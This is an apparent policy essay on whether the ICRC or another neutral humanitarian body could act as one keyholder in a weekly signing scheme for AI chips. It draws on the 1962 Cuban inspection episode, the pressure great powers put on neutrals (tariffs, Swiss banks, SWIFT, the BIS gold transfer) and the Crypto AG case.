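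In civil wars, the ICRC relies on an article common to all four Geneva Conventions, which allows an impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to both the government and the rebels. Maurer (2017), in *Humanitarian action and the pursuit of peace*, a speech he gave as ICRC president, points out that because the ICRC is a private organization and not one made up of governments, talking to it does not change the legal status of either side. A government can therefore accept its help without recognizing an enemy.

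An Assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens sets the ICRC's policy and chooses its own new members. Léopold Boissier, then the ICRC's president, explained the nationality rule in his 1963 Nobel lecture, *Some Aspects of the Mission of the International Committee*. He said that countries at war admitted the ICRC only because its members came from a small, neutral country with no political ambitions. The ICRC's delegates were all Swiss then too, but since the 1990s it has also recruited them from other countries.

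This arrangement has some appeal for a signer because neither Washington nor Beijing can appoint anyone to the Assembly. But neither could remove a member who seemed biased, and Beijing might wonder how independent the ICRC is of the Swiss government. The ICRC's last four presidents all worked as Swiss diplomats or senior officials before taking the job.

### A stricter neutrality than Switzerland's

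Under its principle of neutrality, the Red Cross movement may not take sides in hostilities or engage "at any time" in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. The stated purpose is to keep everyone's confidence.

The second part makes the ICRC's neutrality broader than a state's. It also applies in peacetime, when the law of neutrality does not. Whether to slow down AI is a political controversy by any ordinary standard.

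However, the ICRC takes positions on weapons. It campaigned for the ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and has supported a ban on nuclear weapons, which every nuclear power opposes. It regards these bans as humanitarian questions because of what the weapons do to people. It could also describe an AI system that threatened millions of lives as a humanitarian question.

A campaign, however, leaves the decision to governments. In his Nobel lecture, Boissier described rules that the ICRC had drafted in the 1950s to protect civilians from bombing, whatever the weapon. A Red Cross conference approved them in principle in 1957, the ICRC sent them to governments, and "the answer was silence". A signer's refusal would take effect whether or not governments answered.

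The legal idea of humanitarian aid raises a similar problem. *Impartiality and Neutrality in Humanitarian Law and Practice* (Kalshoven, 2021) begins with a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court held that humanitarian aid was not unlawful interference if it kept to the purposes of the Red Cross, such as preventing and relieving suffering, and went to everyone in need. Preventing an AI disaster arguably fits those purposes, but cutting off computing is coercive, and the court was discussing aid such as food and medicine.

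### The 1962 request to inspect ships bound for Cuba

The ICRC came closest to a signer's job during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships from bringing in more weapons. Three days later an ICRC official visited the UN's office in Geneva to say that Boissier was ready to help.

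In *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis*, Fischer (2001) reconstructs the episode from American, Soviet, UN and Swiss records and thinks this visit probably gave UN Secretary-General U Thant the idea of using the ICRC. On 26 October U Thant suggested to the Soviet delegate that either neutral UN delegates or the ICRC could check ships for arms. Fischer found that the proposal was U Thant's, although many people at the time believed Khrushchev had asked for the Red Cross so that an inspection would look humanitarian. Stevenson (1962), in the American cable *Telegram 1703 from USUN, November 9*, adds that U Thant offered the Soviets a choice between the UN itself, neutral ambassadors in Cuba and the ICRC, and they chose the ICRC.

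Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their main agreement directly, on 28 October. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. They still had to make sure that no new missiles arrived once the Navy left. The Soviets said they would let the Red Cross board their ships, and the Americans agreed as long as the inspectors were all Swiss. On 29 October the UN approached Boissier, who accepted in principle on condition that all three countries, including Cuba, formally requested it.

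The Committee, as the ICRC's governing body was then known, met on 31 October. Maurer describes an extremely secret meeting in a private club in Geneva's old town. Some members feared that such a political task would compromise the ICRC's neutrality and its ability to help victims of war. Others thought it would be immoral to refuse when humanity faced a nuclear war. Dietrich Schindler, a professor of international law, persuaded the members by arguing that the ICRC could not do its humanitarian work after a nuclear war anyway.

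Maurer says the ICRC then accepted the request, but the records from the time are less definite. The Committee sent Paul Rüegger, a former ICRC president and Swiss ambassador, to New York to work out the terms. On 9 November Swiss ministers were told that he was only there to gather information and that the ICRC was still hesitating, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Procès-verbal interne de la 73e séance du 9 novembre 1962* (1962).

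Rüegger proposed that the ICRC recruit about 30 inspectors and station them on neutral ships. The UN would instruct and supervise them, so the ICRC would not be directly responsible for the inspections. If a ship's crew prevented an inspection, the inspectors would report this to the UN. The Americans supplied a list of Swedish ships to charter. Boissier later mentioned another condition, that every maritime power whose ships called at Cuba had to accept the checks. He thought the opposition in several countries with large merchant fleets would have disappeared if the public had known about it.

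The Swiss foreign ministry first told Boissier that it would be hard to turn the mission down, but Foreign Minister Friedrich Traugott Wahlen disagreed, and an official had to telephone him again the same day. According to the Wilson Center's *Note on the Potential ICRC Mission* (1962), a translation of the official's own record, Wahlen feared that the ICRC would become the "arbiter" of a political situation. Boissier replied that refusing would be easier, but that the easier way was not always the right one.

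At the cabinet meeting on 9 November, one minister, Roger Bonvin, thought the ICRC's statutes forbade the mission, and others feared for the ICRC's reputation or Switzerland's. Wahlen reminded them that the government had no delegates in the ICRC and could only advise it. But the ICRC still needed the government's help. *Involvement of the ICRC in the Cuban inspection* (Probst, 1962), a Swiss foreign ministry note, describes the search for reliable and "politically unobjectionable" inspectors, which officials discussed with the chief of the federal police.

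No inspection took place, mainly because the ICRC was too slow. On 7 November the Soviet delegate told Rüegger that inspections would be unnecessary once the missiles had left Cuba, which he expected by 10 November. Rüegger needed "a good week" to get his inspectors to work. Fidel Castro had also delayed the negotiations by refusing to allow any inspection on Cuban soil or in Cuban ports. He did not oppose checks on the high seas, and his government's formal consent had arrived by 9 November. By then the US Navy was sailing up to departing Soviet ships and photographing the missiles on their decks. Rüegger flew home on 10 November.

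### The argument afterwards

On 15 November the ICRC explained itself in a letter to the National Societies (the Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations of individual countries), which started a wider debate. André François-Poncet, president of the French Red Cross and the only National Society leader whose opinion Fischer reports, wanted the ICRC to do more. He proposed a new Geneva Convention that would have the ICRC monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

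Fischer records doubts from inside the Committee and from Swiss politicians and newspapers. Willy Bretscher, a member of the Swiss parliament, wrote in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the ICRC would endanger its neutrality and that the UN should ask neutral states to do the inspecting. A year later Max Petitpierre, a Committee member and former Swiss minister, asked for a meeting to settle the ICRC's direction. He wrote that some of his colleagues wanted a more dynamic policy and others wanted the ICRC to keep to its traditional work.

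The Committee eventually agreed that it would offer its help in a similar crisis only if:

- there was a danger of nuclear war;
- the UN declared itself unable to intervene;
- the mission would be effective and within the principles of the Red Cross;
- all the parties concerned agreed to the ICRC's conditions.

In 1965 an international Red Cross conference in Vienna approved what the ICRC had done and encouraged it to help prevent wars, in agreement with the states concerned. The ICRC's own judgement was more guarded. Its report for 1962, republished online as the *Annual Report of the International Committee* (2010), calls the mission "outside its traditional humanitarian activity" but also a sign of people's confidence in the ICRC.

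### How far Cuba is a precedent

The episode shows that two nuclear rivals could agree on the ICRC within days, and that the ICRC would seriously consider a security task. It is weaker evidence about the ICRC holding a power to stop something, because the inspectors would have searched ships' holds and reported to the UN, and the UN or the US Navy would have decided what to do next. Everyone also expected the job to be short.

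The danger of war had also fallen by the time the ICRC had to decide. The UN made its request the day after Kennedy and Khrushchev announced their agreement, although Boissier and Maurer both describe a choice made on the brink of nuclear war. The Committee therefore never had to choose between helping to prevent a likely war and protecting its other work.

A weekly signer would also have to move faster than the ICRC did in 1962. Eleven days passed between the UN's request and a draft agreement, and the work would have taken about another week to begin. If a new warning about an AI system emerged, a signer might have to decide before the next signature was due. The ICRC could prepare for this by agreeing on the rules in advance, which it had no chance to do in 1962.

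The rule about consent is harder to satisfy. Maurer says the ICRC can act only at the request, or with the agreement, of all interested parties. Under a 3-of-3 rule, its refusal would matter only when both governments wanted to continue, so they could agree to its role at the start and still object strongly when it refused to sign.

Advance consent may be enough, as it is for a gambler who asks a casino to turn him away later. The 1962 terms didn't bind the parties to their consent. The Soviet Union withdrew its support simply by saying that it no longer saw any need for inspections, and Rüegger went home.

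The ICRC might more readily accept a role based on the division of labour that Rüegger proposed. It could keep the key while another body, such as a panel of scientists, decided when to withhold authorization. The ICRC would check only that the instruction was genuine and that the panel had followed its rules. This would require less political judgement from the ICRC, but anyone who wanted to control the key would try to influence the panel instead. The two governments might still blame the ICRC for carrying out the order.

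### What the ICRC would bring, and what it could lose

The strongest argument for the ICRC is that governments already let it do sensitive work when they trust almost nobody else. During the Second World War, its delegates made about 11,000 visits to prison camps, and it ran 14 ships through the blockade with relief for prisoners. In 2017, Maurer counted more than 30 current requests for the ICRC to act as a neutral intermediary. Russia refused Switzerland as a protecting power in 2022 because of the sanctions, but it continued to deal with the ICRC. Evidently, the ICRC doesn't share all of Switzerland's diplomatic problems, even though many of its people are Swiss.

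The ICRC has no army and no AI industry. Swiss voters might use a referendum to block Switzerland from becoming a signer, but they would have no say in what the ICRC's Assembly decides.

The ICRC has turned down tasks that did not fit its rules. In 1982 it agreed to help evacuate Palestinian fighters from Beirut to prevent a battle in the city. But the fighters insisted on keeping their weapons, so the ICRC declined to supervise their departure and took out only the wounded. It has been flexible at other times, as in 1994, when it agreed to help organize elections in the Mexican state of Chiapas because the rebels there required them for peace.

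The main argument against making the ICRC a signer is that it could lose access to prisoners. Suppose it stopped the chips in March and the United States and China went to war over Taiwan in June. Both countries would be holding prisoners whom only the ICRC could visit, and officials who blamed it for the halt would decide whether to let it in. The Geneva Conventions would require them to do so, but governments do not always comply. Russia has let the ICRC see only some of its Ukrainian prisoners, and Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the attack of October 2023.

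Maurer's own limits bear directly on this. The ICRC must not take any action to prevent a conflict that could endanger its ability to help the victims if prevention fails. Schindler's argument was an answer to that worry, since a nuclear war would have left the ICRC with no work to protect. It can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an AI disaster ends the ICRC's work altogether, and *f* the fraction of its work that it would lose to angry governments after a halt. If it signs, it can expect to keep 1 − *p* of its work. If it withholds, and the halt prevents the disaster, it keeps 1 − *f*. Withholding is better for its own mission when

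*p* > *f*

If the ICRC would lose a tenth of its work in a halt, the chance of disaster has to exceed 10% to justify the halt. If a halt would prevent the disaster only half the time, the chance has to exceed about 18%. Few warnings about AI systems would be that clear. Counting everyone else's interest in avoiding a disaster would lower the threshold a lot, but the prisoners and wounded people who need the ICRC would then lose help for the sake of everyone else's safety.

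A false alarm would be particularly bad because the ICRC would have lost access for nothing. The halt itself would also have done humanitarian harm unless the chips had a restricted mode that kept hospital systems running.

The ICRC's habit of confidentiality is another problem. Its delegates usually report what they find in a prison only to the authority in charge, which is why governments let them in. It rarely speaks publicly, and only after private talks have failed. Its best-known failure came from too much caution. In October 1942 the Committee considered a public appeal that alluded to the deportations in Nazi-occupied Europe and decided not to issue it. Philipp Etter, the Swiss president and a Committee member, had come to the meeting to speak against it.

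A signer could show its evidence privately to the US and Chinese governments, which would suit the ICRC. But companies and hospitals worldwide would want to know why their computers had stopped. The ICRC could explain a halt publicly and still keep its prison findings confidential. It would then have to persuade prison authorities that it would not disclose those findings too, and some would use the halt as an excuse to keep its delegates out.

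### Donors and cuts

Governments provide most of the ICRC's money. In the early 2020s, the United States alone contributed roughly a quarter to a third of the ICRC's income, while China gave well under 1%. China could therefore see the ICRC as dependent on the United States, and the United States could threaten to stop its funding if the ICRC withheld its signature.

The ICRC is already short of money. In November 2025 it announced a 2026 budget of 1.8 billion Swiss francs, 17% less than the year before, and the loss of about 2,900 full-time positions. About a third of these were voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. GDN Online reported that the cuts amounted to about 15% of a worldwide staff of 18,500 and came as donors reduced their support, including the largest, the United States. Bluewin's *ICRC has to give up 2900 full-time positions worldwide* (2025) reports that the cuts affected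 about 200 people at the Geneva headquarters.

A 17% budget cut that leaves 1.8 billion francs is a loss of about 370 million. If the United States still paid a quarter of the remaining budget, losing its contribution would cost another 450 million. The ICRC would have to choose between its signature and much of its work in places such as Sudan and Ukraine. A separate fund for the key would keep the signing office open, but it would not replace an American donation to the field hospitals.

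The cuts don't show that the ICRC would give in to pressure. It kept working through them, and a donor that is already reducing its payments has less money left to threaten to withhold. But a new duty unrelated to war victims would be hard to justify to its remaining staff.

### The data breach

Attackers entered ICRC servers on 9 November 2021 and reached personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. According to the ICRC's unusually frank account, *Cyber attack on ICRC: What we know* (2022), the attackers used a critical flaw in a login program for which the ICRC had not installed an available fix in time. They then posed as legitimate users and administrators, so encrypting the data did not protect it. They had also written code specifically for these servers, identifying one by its hardware address.

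A security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly within 70 days of the breach, which the ICRC confirmed on 18 January 2022. The ICRC has never said who was responsible. It assumed the attackers had copied the data but did not know of any being published or sold.

A signer would issue ten weekly signatures in 70 days. An intruder who could pose as an administrator for that long might not need to steal the private key, because he could make the signing machine use it. Under a 3-of-3 scheme, he could not keep the chips running with the ICRC's signature alone, but he could stop them by blocking it.

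The comparison is a little unfair to the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of software fixes a year on a network serving offices worldwide. A signing machine would do one job and could stay off the internet. The attackers are the more lasting concern. They spent considerable resources on a list of missing people, and would presumably spend far more on a key that could stop the world's AI chips.

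### The digital emblem and the Luxembourg office

The ICRC has become more capable in computing since then. In November 2022 it opened a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg, which the ICRC's *Luxembourg* page describes as a safe place to test digital services before offering them to people in war zones. The delegation works with the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity, a public agency, on ICRC security tools and training. It also has its own agreement on legal immunities, which is the subject of *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025).

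The ICRC's most relevant project is the digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross painted on a hospital roof. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (Vignati, 2026) describes it as an authenticated symbol that would show people carrying out cyber operations that the law of war protects a particular system. The ICRC launched the project's operational phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

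One design, ADEM, comes from Felix Linker of ETH Zurich, who collaborates with the ICRC, according to the notes to Linker's *The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace*. ADEM uses the same kind of digital signature as a compute authorization. A hospital's server gives out a short signed message stating that it is protected, and a government or another recognized authority signs a statement that the hospital's key is genuine. An attacker's software can check both signatures without revealing that an attack is coming. ADEM allows this because attackers would not look for an emblem if doing so exposed them.

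The ICRC's experience with public keys, with working out who vouches for whom, and with getting governments to discuss a common technical standard would be useful in a signer. But the emblem only gives information, and Seydtaghia notes in *ICRC launches a digital emblem* that it is not yet clear whether armed forces or hackers will respect it. A failure of a signer's system would have wider effects, because it would stop chips around the world, while a hospital whose emblem is ignored is about as exposed as it was before.

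The emblem also requires no judgement about AI. Someone has to establish that a server belongs to a hospital, which is much easier than deciding whether a new model is dangerous. The ICRC probably couldn't use the emblem to protect its own signing machine, because the emblem is for medical and humanitarian work. An army whose data centres the machine could stop would have good grounds to call this use of the emblem a misuse.

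### What the ICRC has said about AI

The ICRC has written a lot about AI in war. In 2021 it called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The ICRC has also argued that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. In 2024 it published a policy on its own use of AI.

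These statements cover particular uses of AI, mostly by armed forces, and not whether anyone should slow AI development in general. Nobody appears to have publicly asked the ICRC to hold a compute key, and it does not appear to have commented on the idea. If it became a signer, critics could quote its views on autonomous weapons, because several military powers oppose a treaty. Those views would also be evidence that it can disagree with those governments in public and still work with them.

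### Other humanitarian bodies

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, known in 1962 as the League, is separate from the ICRC and coordinates disaster relief by more than 190 National Societies. At the cabinet meeting on 9 November 1962, the Swiss president wondered whether the League was competing with the ICRC for the Cuban mission. The Federation is more international than the ICRC, and both the American and the Chinese Red Cross belong to it. But National Societies officially assist their own governments, so the United States and China would have some influence inside the Federation if it were a signer. In 2023 its members elected an American, Kate Forbes, as president.

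Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) would be harder to threaten with a loss of funding. More than 90% of its income comes from private donors, and in 2016 it stopped taking funds from the European Union and its member states in protest at their treatment of migrants. It would also readily explain a halt in public. Its French founders included doctors who had disliked the Red Cross's silence during the Biafran war in Nigeria, and speaking out about what its staff see is part of its purpose. Governments have expelled it for this, and a government that wanted a discreet signer would probably not choose it.

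The Sovereign Order of Malta is a Catholic order that runs hospitals and relief work and has some features of a state. It has almost no territory, but it issues passports, has diplomatic relations with more than 110 countries and sends observers to the UN. Its diplomatic status might protect a signing office better than an ordinary charity's legal status could. But it has full diplomatic relations with neither the United States nor China, and in 2022 Pope Francis replaced its leadership and gave it a new constitution.

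## How great powers pressure neutral custodians

A great power could want four different things from a neutral signer:

- a signature in a week when the signer thinks the chips should stop;
- a refusal to sign, so that a rival's chips stop;
- the key itself, or a copy of it;
- silence about an exception, such as an army that has secretly unlocked its chips.

Under the 3-of-3 rule, where all three keyholders must sign, Washington and Beijing might both demand the neutral's signature in the same week, but neither would need to demand its refusal, because either could block authorization by withholding its own signature. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the neutral's refusal could be decisive, so a power that wants to block authorization has reason to demand it.

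A government that obtained a copy of the key would do more lasting damage than one that made the neutral give in once, because it could sign in the neutral's name every week, perhaps without the neutral ever knowing. Staying silent is the easiest option for the neutral, because it doesn't have to do anything and can go on describing itself as neutral.

Nobody has yet had a compute key to demand, but governments have pressed neutrals for close equivalents of all four.

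### Trade and supply

In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, among the highest rates in President Trump's worldwide tariffs (TRT World, 2025). The dispute was over the American trade deficit with Switzerland, not Swiss neutrality. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss president that year, tried to negotiate a lower rate and failed. Guy Parmelin, then economics minister, gave much of the credit for the eventual deal to a White House meeting between Trump and Swiss business leaders on 4 November (Duran, 2025, *Switzerland, United States Reach Deal to Cut Tariffs*).

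Ten days after that meeting, the two governments announced a ceiling of 15%. The Swiss side promised to invest $200 billion in the United States, and Switzerland agreed to lower its tariffs on some American fish and farm products, according to the Swiss government's *Reduction in US additional tariffs to enter into force retroactively* (2025). But the Swiss government's *Declaration of intent between the USA and Switzerland on US additional tariffs* (2025) describes the memorandum behind the deal as non-binding, so Washington could raise the rate again without breaking a treaty.

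Washington could use the same tariff pressure on a Swiss signer, and it would care far more about a halt to AI computing than about a trade deficit. Swiss companies would probably add to the pressure. The business leaders who went to the White House in November 2025 to get the tariff lowered would have a strong reason to ask the Federal Council to sign.

The United States can also restrict the supply of chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The eighteen close partners in the top tier could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Switzerland was in the second tier with most of the world, and its buyers could import no more than the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips over three years without special authorization. Of the eight candidate states compared earlier, only Ireland was in the top tier. A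 second-tier government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington to align its export controls with those of the United States.

Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025, before Switzerland had to decide whether to accept that offer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that American policy has been erratic since, and advises middle powers to be careful about depending on AI technology they do not control. A signer that needed American chips to test AI systems would have the same problem.

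A state that controls a hub in an economic network can threaten to cut off everyone who depends on it. Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this weaponized interdependence. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies the idea to AI chips, most of which American companies design. In August 2020 the United States told chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea that they would lose access to American software and equipment if they kept supplying the Chinese company Huawei. A government with this power could make the same threat to a foreign company that services a custodian's signing machine.

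The AI Diffusion Rule's offer of more chips in return for matching export controls has a Cold War precedent. In 1949 and 1950 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a secret committee to keep strategic goods away from communist countries. Switzerland refused to join because it considered membership incompatible with neutrality. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) recounts that Switzerland did limit its exports of these goods to their 1949–50 level, which satisfied Britain and France but not the United States. Washington then blocked many Swiss purchases of essential American goods.

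Harold Linder, a State Department official, went to Bern in July 1951 to settle the matter. In a secret telegram, Patterson (1951), the American minister there, relayed Linder's report of the first meeting. The Swiss offered to cap new orders for the most sensitive goods at about $5 million a year and to complete existing contracts. The Americans calculated that under this offer, exports in 1951 might be nearly twice the level the Swiss called normal.

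Linder wanted no exports of these goods, and the Swiss answered that their special position made an embargo "impossible". When a Swiss negotiator asked what would happen to his country's applications to buy American goods, Linder said he could not recommend approving them. Patterson reported in the next telegram that the whole American delegation thought the Swiss were "shaken by firmness" of the American position.

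Within three weeks, Linder and the Swiss trade official Jean Hotz had reached an oral understanding. Switzerland would reduce its exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level, under limits slightly looser than CoCom's. Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper, according to the historian Sacha Zala, quoted in *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* (Wong Sak Hoi, 2024). The agreement had little effect on Swiss trade overall, although machine exports suffered. Switzerland ended it in September 1954, after CoCom relaxed its rules, but kept restrictions that the Soviets considered too strict.

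The Hotz–Linder understanding shows how a neutral can satisfy a great power in private while publicly denying any commitment. Pressure was not the only reason it worked, as Jensen-Eriksen cites a British official who suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". A Swiss signer today might find it easier to overlook an American exception than a Chinese one, and Beijing would know this history.

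China has also used trade to apply pressure. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to the jailed Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. The committee is independent of the Norwegian government, but China froze political contacts and trade talks with Norway and obstructed imports of Norwegian salmon. Relations returned to normal only in December 2016, when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. The committee never withdrew the prize. A signing office independent of the Swiss government might also resist pressure, but its independence would not protect Switzerland from retaliation.

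### Finance

Swiss banks once promised their customers secrecy, and Swiss law made it a crime to break that promise. After the 2008 financial crisis, American authorities accused UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, of helping rich Americans evade taxes. A criminal conviction in the United States might have destroyed the bank. In February 2009, UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of about 250 customers.

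The Swiss financial regulator had ordered the bank to hand over the account holders' names. A Swiss court ruled in 2010 that the regulator had broken the law, but the supreme court reversed that decision the next year because the bank's collapse would have endangered the whole economy. The United States had meanwhile sued for the names of up to 52,000 more account holders, and the Swiss government agreed to supply data on about 4,450 accounts. More than 100 other Swiss banks later paid over $7.5 billion in American fines, as Wong Sak Hoi reports, and banking secrecy now applies only within Switzerland.

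The United States was enforcing its tax laws against real wrongdoing, so the custodian was not innocent. But the case is the closest Swiss equivalent to a demand for the key. Swiss law protected the secret until the consequences of protecting it became too severe, and the demands continued after UBS's first disclosure.

Private lawsuits in American courts can also put pressure on neutral custodians. In 1995 the World Jewish Congress filed a class action in New York for Holocaust victims and heirs whom Swiss banks had denied access to dormant accounts, and three years later the banks settled for $1.25 billion. Companies that lost money in a halt might also sue a signer in an American court, unless the signer had legal immunity.

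SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that describes itself as neutral, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. Losing access to it makes international payments slow and difficult, and it has faced demands to exclude one side of a dispute. In March 2012 it disconnected about 30 Iranian banks because a new European Union law required it to. Members of the US Congress were also preparing sanctions against SWIFT. It reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran.

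SWIFT maintains that governments decide on sanctions and that it follows the law that applies to it. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, and American sanctions returned that November. The EU opposed them and no European law required SWIFT to act, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. In March 2022 the EU ordered it to cut off seven Russian banks, with more to follow, and it complied.

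After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's payment records, which it could do because SWIFT had a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT, too, kept this arrangement quiet, and most customers learned about it from American newspapers in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing messages from within Europe at the American centre. To keep seeing them, the United States had to negotiate an agreement with the EU in 2010, which gave the EU a say in the terms. A signer should similarly keep its key and backups out of both rivals' territory.

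A neutral channel can depend on one side's permission, as Switzerland found in 2020 when it set up a way to pay for humanitarian exports to Iran. American sanctions exempted food and medicine, but banks were too afraid of penalties to handle the payments. The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement solved this for Swiss exporters. The US Treasury assured the participating bank that it would not face sanctions, and in return the exporters gave the Treasury details of their business in Iran. A trial payment of 2.3 million euros that January covered cancer and transplant drugs. The United States gained this control over the channel without having to threaten the Swiss government, because banks already feared penalties. A signer also needs a bank, and could struggle to pay its staff if banks thought serving it was risky.

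### Custody

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks, founded in 1930. Czechoslovakia deposited gold with it in the 1930s as the threat from Germany grew, and the BIS kept that gold in an account at the Bank of England. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Within days, the Czechoslovak central bank ordered the BIS to transfer gold to an account of the German central bank, and the BIS obeyed. According to the BIS, it later turned out that the Czechoslovak officials had issued the order under duress.

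The gold was worth £5.6 million and weighed about 23 tonnes. About £4 million of it went to banks in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the rest was sold in London, according to Quinn (2013), who drew on Bank of England records. The Germans did not have to threaten the BIS because they could threaten its customer. The order came from the right institution in the right form, so to refuse it, the BIS would have had to judge that the officials in Prague were no longer free, which it could have considered a political question.

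The Czechoslovak central bank also had about 27 tonnes of gold in its own name at the Bank of England, and the Germans had it order the transfer of that too. The gold stayed there because the British government had blocked Czechoslovak assets. Britain, which was not neutral towards the occupation, protected the gold better than a custodian that followed its customer's instructions.

Prompt obedience also made the BIS useful. According to the BIS, between October 1938 and June 1940 it shipped about 130 tonnes of gold to New York for eight central banks, including those of Poland, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, all of which Germany invaded. A custodian that questioned every order might have been too slow to help these banks.

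If the ICRC only carried out the decisions of a scientific panel, it would have the same weakness, because anyone who coerced the panel could have a valid instruction sent to the ICRC. The ICRC would need the right to refuse instructions given under duress and a way to detect duress, such as meeting the panel's members in person or agreeing with them on a secret warning phrase.

In 2023 Qatar took custody of about $6 billion that South Korea owed Iran for oil and that American sanctions had trapped in South Korean banks. The United States let the money move through Switzerland to restricted accounts in Qatar. The accounts would pay for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods without giving Iran any cash. On 18 September, once the money had arrived, the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners.

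After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, members of Congress demanded that the money be kept from Iran, which supports Hamas. On 12 October, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo told House Democrats that the United States and Qatar had an understanding that Iran would not use the money for the time being. The two governments published no new agreement. Iran said that the money was its own and that the United States could not go back on the deal, but Iran had already released the prisoners.

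Qatar could defeat the deal's purpose without breaking its written terms by approving no payments. Algeria's escrow in 1981 was harder to undermine because the hostages left and the money moved on the same day. Qatar's custody was open-ended, and each payment gave Washington another chance to object. A weekly signature resembles Qatar's accounts more than Algeria's escrow because the signer must decide again each week.

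### Crypto AG

A government that already controls a neutral custodian's machines doesn't need to pressure the custodian. Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments over several decades. Many of them trusted it partly because it was Swiss. American intelligence agencies had worked with its Swedish owner since the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company. Crypto AG sold some customers machines with deliberately weak encryption that the two agencies could break. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until the company was broken up in 2018.

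Reporters revealed the ownership in February 2020, and the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, opened an inquiry that month. It questioned 32 current and former federal employees. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines.

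The Swiss service did not stop this. It began collecting technical information so that it could break the ciphers itself, and later obtained dependable access with American consent. According to Swissinfo, it could read messages from the manipulated machines starting in 2002. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG had done. It considered the cooperation legal under Swiss law, but criticized the service for not telling its ministers.

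*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a blog post that translates parts of the inquiry's findings, says that only the head of the Swiss intelligence service, his successors and at most two other employees knew the secret. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without finding out who owned it, although another Swiss agency already knew. Markus Seiler, who led the merged intelligence service from 2010, learned more in 2017 and declined to accept a note about what to do. No defence minister learned the secret until August 2019. Between 2011 and 2014, the service destroyed correspondence with foreign agencies that it was supposed to keep.

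Scholars disagree about whether this breached Swiss neutrality. Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer in Zurich, told Swissinfo that it was a clear violation because a permanently neutral state cannot act as one side's ally in a conflict. Goetschel, who called Switzerland a postman in Iran, thought the question mattered only if the authorities knew. The inquiry found that a few officials knew but their ministers did not, so whether the authorities knew is also in dispute.

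The Crypto AG case involved two of the four demands. American intelligence had the equivalent of a copied key, and Swiss intelligence kept quiet in return for a share of the results. Philippe Bauer, a member of the inquiry, called the eavesdropping a service to Switzerland, and it helped the country when Libya was holding two Swiss businessmen, as Swissinfo reports. Algeria, another neutral, used Crypto AG machines while its diplomats carried proposals between Washington and Tehran in 1980, so the Americans could read some of the mediator's messages.

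A rigged signing machine could compromise a compute key without its custodian knowing. If the machine generated the private key from numbers that only looked random, whoever had built in the flaw could work out the key without asking for it. The Swiss government could then sincerely say that nobody else had a copy. That would do little to reassure Beijing, since Swiss ministers could have denied knowing about Crypto AG just as sincerely.

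The inquiry believed that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and it considered their ability to inspect and even influence the designs an important safeguard. Swiss manufacture alone did not guarantee security, since a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies and to UBS. American and Chinese engineers would therefore both need to inspect a signing machine and be present when it generated the key.

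Espionage also helps a great power judge how much pressure it needs. In spring 1946, a Swiss delegation spent about three months in Washington negotiating over German assets in Swiss banks. The US Army was reading the delegation's messages to Bern and knew its goals and tactics, according to ACIPSS (2021), an Austrian centre for intelligence studies.

### Neutrals that held out

The 1946 talks ended Switzerland's long refusal to yield to American pressure. In June 1941 the United States froze Switzerland's gold reserves in New York to make it stop trading with Germany. Switzerland kept trading until near the end of the war, and even lent Germany money to buy war materiel. It could resist Washington because Germany and its allies surrounded it and could do it much more harm. Switzerland was hardly acting independently, but its case shows that one great power's pressure can cancel another's.

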